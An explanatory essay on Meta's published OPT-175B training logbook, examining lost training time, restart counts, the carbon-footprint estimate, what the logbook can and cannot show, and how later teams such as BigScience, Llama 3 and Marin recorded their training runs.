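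The team would not have needed different hardware to use bfloat16, because A100 GPUs support it. BigScience had suspected float16 of causing irreversible divergences in its earlier experiments on V100 GPUs. It trained its final model on A100s with bfloat16, and *BLOOM* reports that this solved the problem. The earlier experiments also used a smaller model and different GPUs, so the improvement may not be due to bfloat16 alone. But *Cerebras-GPT* likewise reports that bfloat16 made training much more stable and removed the need for dynamic loss scaling, though some low-precision problems remained.

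Bfloat16 would probably have spared the OPT team many of its restarts. It would not necessarily have stopped the activations from growing, and it could not have prevented divergences with other causes. Teague listed the difference between bfloat16 and FP16 among the questions still open after the talk.

### How much of the time went into training

Teague remarks that to call this 33 days of "continuous" training would be a misnomer. Dividing the 33 days of computation by the length of the run gives the share of time that went into useful training. Accounts of that length differ:

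| Length of the run | Basis | Useful share | Days lost | Cost at $2,500 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 days | Zhu and colleagues | 61% | 21 | $1.3 million |
| 56 days | Susan Zhang | 59% | 23 | $1.4 million |
| 63 days | 5 November to 6 January | 52% | 30 | $1.8 million |

The abandoned run 11 probably explains the week between the last two figures. Counting back 56 days from 6 January gives 11 or 12 November. If Zhang was counting only run 12, run 11 lasted about a week, a plausible length for a first attempt that soon ran into trouble. Neither Teague's minutes nor the OPT paper gives the date of the switch, so this is an inference. On this reading, the 59% figure covers only the final run, while the 52% figure also includes run 11. The source of the 54-day figure is unclear. Zhu and colleagues give it on a slide that also lists about 922 GPUs, most likely a mistake for 992.

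The difference between 992 and 1,024 GPUs matters less. With 992 GPUs, the estimate rises to 34 days, and the useful share rises to 61% of 56 days, or 54% of 63 days.

The speed is a more important uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues wrote that each GPU reached "up to" 147 trillion operations per second, and the newer version of Megatron made training faster partway through. If the average speed was below 147 trillion, the machines ran for more than 34 days and were idle for less time than the table implies. This would fit the slide in which Zhu and colleagues attribute 18 of the 54 days to errors, leaving 36 for training.

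The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* puts the loss much higher, at 56% of the total time. Its calculation may leave out the repeated forward pass, which was part of the planned work. Without that pass, 992 GPUs would need only 25 days, and a 56-day run would appear to have wasted 55% of its time. By either estimate, OPT-175B lost far more of its time than the 3% to 5% that *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports for a job on about 32,000 GPUs.

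Zhang and colleagues did not say how much of the lost time came from hardware and how much from divergences. If hardware had caused all of it, the 105 restarts would account for an average of about five hours each. That seems too long for restarts that were mostly automatic, so work discarded after divergences probably made up a substantial part of the 23 days.

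## What the logbook lets a reader check, and what later teams published

In the OPT paper, Zhang and colleagues cover the breakdowns and changes of plan in a few paragraphs and describe only the run that succeeded. Readers of the logbook can also follow the attempts the team abandoned and the reasons the engineers gave at the time.

Those reasons are hard to recover from any other record. The team's software automatically plotted the loss and other measurements. Such a graph can show that the learning rate dropped on a certain day, but not whether an engineer lowered it because the loss looked risky, to try out an idea, or by mistake. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* makes this point about the logbook.

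The logbook also documents a lot of manual work. The team used Slurm, a program that assigns jobs to machines and lists each node as allocated, idle or drained (out of service because it might be faulty). The engineers updated these assignments by hand and typed commands to resume the run. Zhang and colleagues suggested that earlier papers left out such details because their authors could not afford to test the changes they had made mid-run.

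On the forum Hacker News, a reader named nharada described the logbook as "the true secret sauce", meaning the unpublished tricks that make training work. Another reader noticed that Meta's engineers kept the logbook without special software, adding each new entry to the top of a document.

The published logbook differs slightly from the one Meta's team wrote. *OPT-175B*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, compares it with a second logbook, which covers the smaller models. Tool names that contain "azure" in the second logbook have "cloud" in its place in the main one. Someone at Meta apparently removed the provider's name from the main logbook but missed it in the second. The edit is harmless, but readers can't tell whether Meta changed anything else.

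### Checking the carbon claim

Zhang and colleagues state in the OPT paper's abstract that OPT-175B took only one seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint "to develop". They put the footprints at 75 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for OPT-175B and 500 for GPT-3. This unit converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

They did not show how they arrived at 75 tons, but a later paper from Meta contains the numbers needed to work it out. For *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's researchers went back to the OPT logs and assumed 34 days of training on 992 GPUs, each drawing its rated maximum of 400 watts. They also reported that OPT's electricity supply emitted 0.231 kilograms per kilowatt-hour:

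34 days × 24 hours × 992 GPUs × 0.4 kilowatts ≈ 324,000 kilowatt-hours

324,000 kilowatt-hours × 0.231 kilograms ≈ 75 tons

The match suggests that the OPT team did the same calculation. But the training would have taken 34 days on 992 GPUs only if nothing had interrupted it, so the 75-ton figure leaves out the roughly three weeks that the final run lost to failures and divergences, as well as run 11, the false starts before it and the smaller models.

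Zhang and colleagues acknowledged most of this in a footnote, where they estimated that the total footprint was "roughly 2× higher" with "ablations, baselines and downtime" included. Ablations are experiments that change one thing at a time to find out what it does, and the baselines are the smaller OPT models. Doubling the figure gives 150 tons, or 30% of GPT-3's footprint instead of 15%.

The footnote may even mean three times as much, which would be 225 tons. The final training of BigScience's model, BLOOM, accounted for about 37% of that project's emissions, so the whole project emitted about 2.7 times as much as that training. *BLOOM* describes this as slightly less than the OPT team's estimate, which makes sense only if BigScience's researchers read "2× higher" as triple.

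Either reading is possible. Running all 1,024 GPUs at full power for the entire three months would have emitted about 209 tons. The smaller OPT models have about 120 billion weights in total, so training them would have added about 51 tons if Meta used the same amount of text and trained them as efficiently as OPT-175B.

The one-seventh figure is more defensible as a comparison of two final training runs, because the GPT-3 estimate also leaves out experiments. But the GPT-3 estimate includes data-centre overhead such as cooling, according to *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023), and Meta's 75 tons apparently don't. *LLaMA* adds 10% for this overhead and gets 82 tons, which is closer to one sixth of the GPT-3 estimate.

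| What the OPT figure covers | Tons | Share of GPT-3's 500 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted final run, GPUs only | 75 | 15% |
| The same run with data centre overhead | 82 | 16% |
| The same run and overhead, on average US electricity | 137 | 27% |
| Meta's 75 tons, doubled for the rest of the project | 150 | 30% |
| Meta's 75 tons, tripled for the rest of the project | 225 | 45% |

Much of the carbon saving came from factors other than Meta's training methods. *BLOOM* lists 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3, 3.6 times the 356 that *LLaMA* gives for OPT. The rest of the difference, a factor of about 1.7, comes from cleaner electricity. Meta AI credited the saving to combining two software methods for splitting the model across GPUs, but the only gain it reported for its software was a 17% speed advantage over Nvidia's published results. The OPT paper also credits newer GPUs, which probably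 contributed much more.

All these figures for OPT omit some emissions. Luccioni and colleagues measured the power use of the cluster that trained BLOOM. They attributed 24.7 tons to the GPUs' work, 14.6 to keeping the servers and other equipment switched on, and 11.2 to manufacturing the equipment. Meta's 75 tons cover only the GPUs' work, which made up less than half of BLOOM's 50.5-ton total. If keeping OPT's cluster switched on took proportionally as much electricity, its 75 tons would rise to about 119, not counting manufacturing, downtime or experiments.

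Meta's researchers wrote that they hoped the logbook would highlight the gap between a theoretical estimate that assumes no failures and one that covers the whole development of a model. Outsiders' estimates can be far off without such details. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated 220 tons for BLOOM, compared with published figures of 50 to 80, because of its assumptions about where the model was trained and how the electricity was generated.

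Meta reported emissions more fully for its next models. The main text of *LLaMA* estimates that developing the four models emitted 1,015 tons of CO2 equivalent. The paper's table covers only the four final training runs, which account for 300 tons, about 30% of the total.

### What the logbook can't establish

The logbook is much weaker evidence about which fixes worked. The engineers often changed several things together, and Teague reports that they settled most decisions by debate. A note can show that the team believed a lower clipping threshold would help and that training then recovered, but not what would have happened without the change.

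Zhang and colleagues anticipated this criticism, writing that fully testing such changes would have meant "drastically increasing the compute budget". A rough calculation supports them. Three changes, such as a new activation function, learned word positions and a lower clipping threshold, make eight combinations. If each test took two days on the full cluster, at about $120,000, trying every combination once would have taken 16 days and cost nearly $1 million. Some runs diverge by chance, so the team would have needed to repeat the tests to be confident in the results.

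OpenAI had used a less ambitious option for OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI's researchers altered the system many times over ten months while keeping what it had already learned. They then trained a second version, called Rerun, without such alterations, using about a fifth as much computing as the first.

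Rerunning the training with the final settings from the beginning would show whether they work together, but not which of them matter. For OPT-175B, this would have taken another 33 days even if nothing broke, and cost about $2 million. That is a lot to spend on a model that already exists, but other teams would have learned whether they could copy Meta's settings and expect a smoother run.

The logbook is also mainly about engineering, because the people on duty wrote about the broken nodes, unstable losses and settings they had to deal with. Training ended in January 2022, four months before the release, so the log could hardly cover why Meta published the model or how it chose the terms.

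The logbook is also a poor guide to the choice of training data, which the team had largely settled before the final run. The OPT paper gives only part of the reasoning and does not explain why the team judged some parts of the Pile unsuitable. The team conceded that the data deserved more scrutiny, and described the usual practice as feeding a model as much text as possible with minimal selection. A reader who wants to know why OPT-175B produces toxic text would learn more from the paper's list of sources than from the logbook.

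### Whether it was the first such log

Teague's minutes describe OPT's log as "apparently" the first released by a large language model's team. Someone on Hacker News had already pointed to OpenAI Five as an earlier example. The paper on that system lists dated changes from June 2018 to April 2019, with the number of parameters after each one. On 26 August 2018, for example, the researchers doubled the size of the model's memory component, which increased the parameters from 44 million to 157 million. Susan Zhang helped develop OpenAI Five before she joined Meta.

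But OpenAI's table for OpenAI Five, which was not a language model, leaves out minor changes and any major ones that the team reversed because training failed. The researchers also wrote that they had estimated the project's computing from a simplified history that didn't track every crash and restart. Failed changes and crashes take up much of the OPT logbook.

Meta did not invent the practice of documenting large language model training in public. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list of public training logbooks, includes BigScience's "chronicles" of its 2021 experiments with a model of 108 billion parameters. The OPT paper also links to the training curves BigScience was publishing for BLOOM, its larger model. But BigScience was still working on BLOOM in May 2022, and Meta's logbook was probably the first daily log of a finished language model the size of GPT-3.

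### Who used the records

Sameer Singh suggested to IEEE Spectrum that the process notes might prove more useful than the model. Four years later, that looks right, at least for teaching. Newer models have made OPT-175B obsolete, but engineers still have to deal with failed machines and unstable training. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* uses the logbook as its main example of how training at scale differs from training a small model. In 2026 instructors were still showing OPT's restart counts next to those of newer models. In a course at Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) set aside about an hour for keeping a run going and half an hour for starting one.

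Hardware reliability researchers have also used OPT's figures. Zhu and colleagues and the survey of distributed training discussed earlier differ on how much time OPT lost. This illustrates a practical weakness of Meta's daily log, which was published without a final account of the hours, so each reader has to add them up.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) used OPT checkpoints from different stages of training to compare how models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters learn to predict the next token, generate longer text and perform other tasks. The study needed these intermediate checkpoints because a finished model's weights don't show the order in which it learned things. Three of the eight researchers had also worked on the OPT paper, so the study is better evidence that the checkpoints were valuable than that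 outsiders could easily use them.

### Logs, tables and retrospectives

Singh also hoped that this kind of openness would become the norm. By February 2024, ML Engineering listed six public training records: two from BigScience, one each for OPT-175B and GLM-130B, one for an image-and-text model from Hugging Face, and a section of the paper on Bloomberg's financial language model. The list may be incomplete, though its compilers had asked readers to report missing records.

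Meta itself moved to summaries. For Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. That is one about every three hours, compared with one every 13 hours for OPT-175B, but the cluster was more than 16 times as large. Adjusting for size reverses the comparison:

OPT-175B: 992 GPUs × 56 days × 24 hours ÷ 105 restarts ≈ 12,700 GPU-hours per restart

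Llama 3: 16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours ÷ 419 interruptions ≈ 50,700 GPU-hours per interruption

By this measure, Llama 3's machines were about four times as reliable as OPT's. Automation also handled about 99% of Llama 3's interruptions, while the OPT engineers had to restart their run by hand in about a third of cases.

Llama 3's totals are more useful than OPT's 114 pages of notes for comparing training projects, since a reader can quickly check them against another project's totals. OPT's logbook would be more helpful to a team facing an unfamiliar divergence, because it records what the engineers thought was happening and which repairs they tried first.

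Marin, an open project for building language models that began at Stanford University, publishes retrospectives on its training runs and reports on individual experiments. A team writes a retrospective once it knows how the training turned out, so the team can correct early misunderstandings and explain which problems mattered. It can also forget its wrong guesses or make a lucky decision look planned. OPT's engineers wrote their entries before they knew whether a fix would work, so the logbook preserves more of their uncertainty. Marin's experiment reports can add evidence about the effect of a single change, because an experiment can isolate that change.

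People who write a retrospective also choose which problems to mention. In a daily log, readers can find details the company didn't mean to point out, as Lockwood did when he compared the names of Meta's tools.

### Meta's practice since OPT

Meta no longer develops the code that accompanied the logbook. The *metaseq* entry in ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open source software, lists the repository as archived and last updated on 27 April 2024. Archived GitHub repositories are read-only, so people can still read and copy the contents, but Meta would have to unarchive the repository to correct or add anything.

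In August 2026 Meta announced that it would focus on models with open weights. It released one called Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay on the company's approach to AI and its governance. Open weights let outsiders run and alter a model, as the OPT release did. People would also need the training records to find out how often the model's training failed or what the engineers changed to rescue it.
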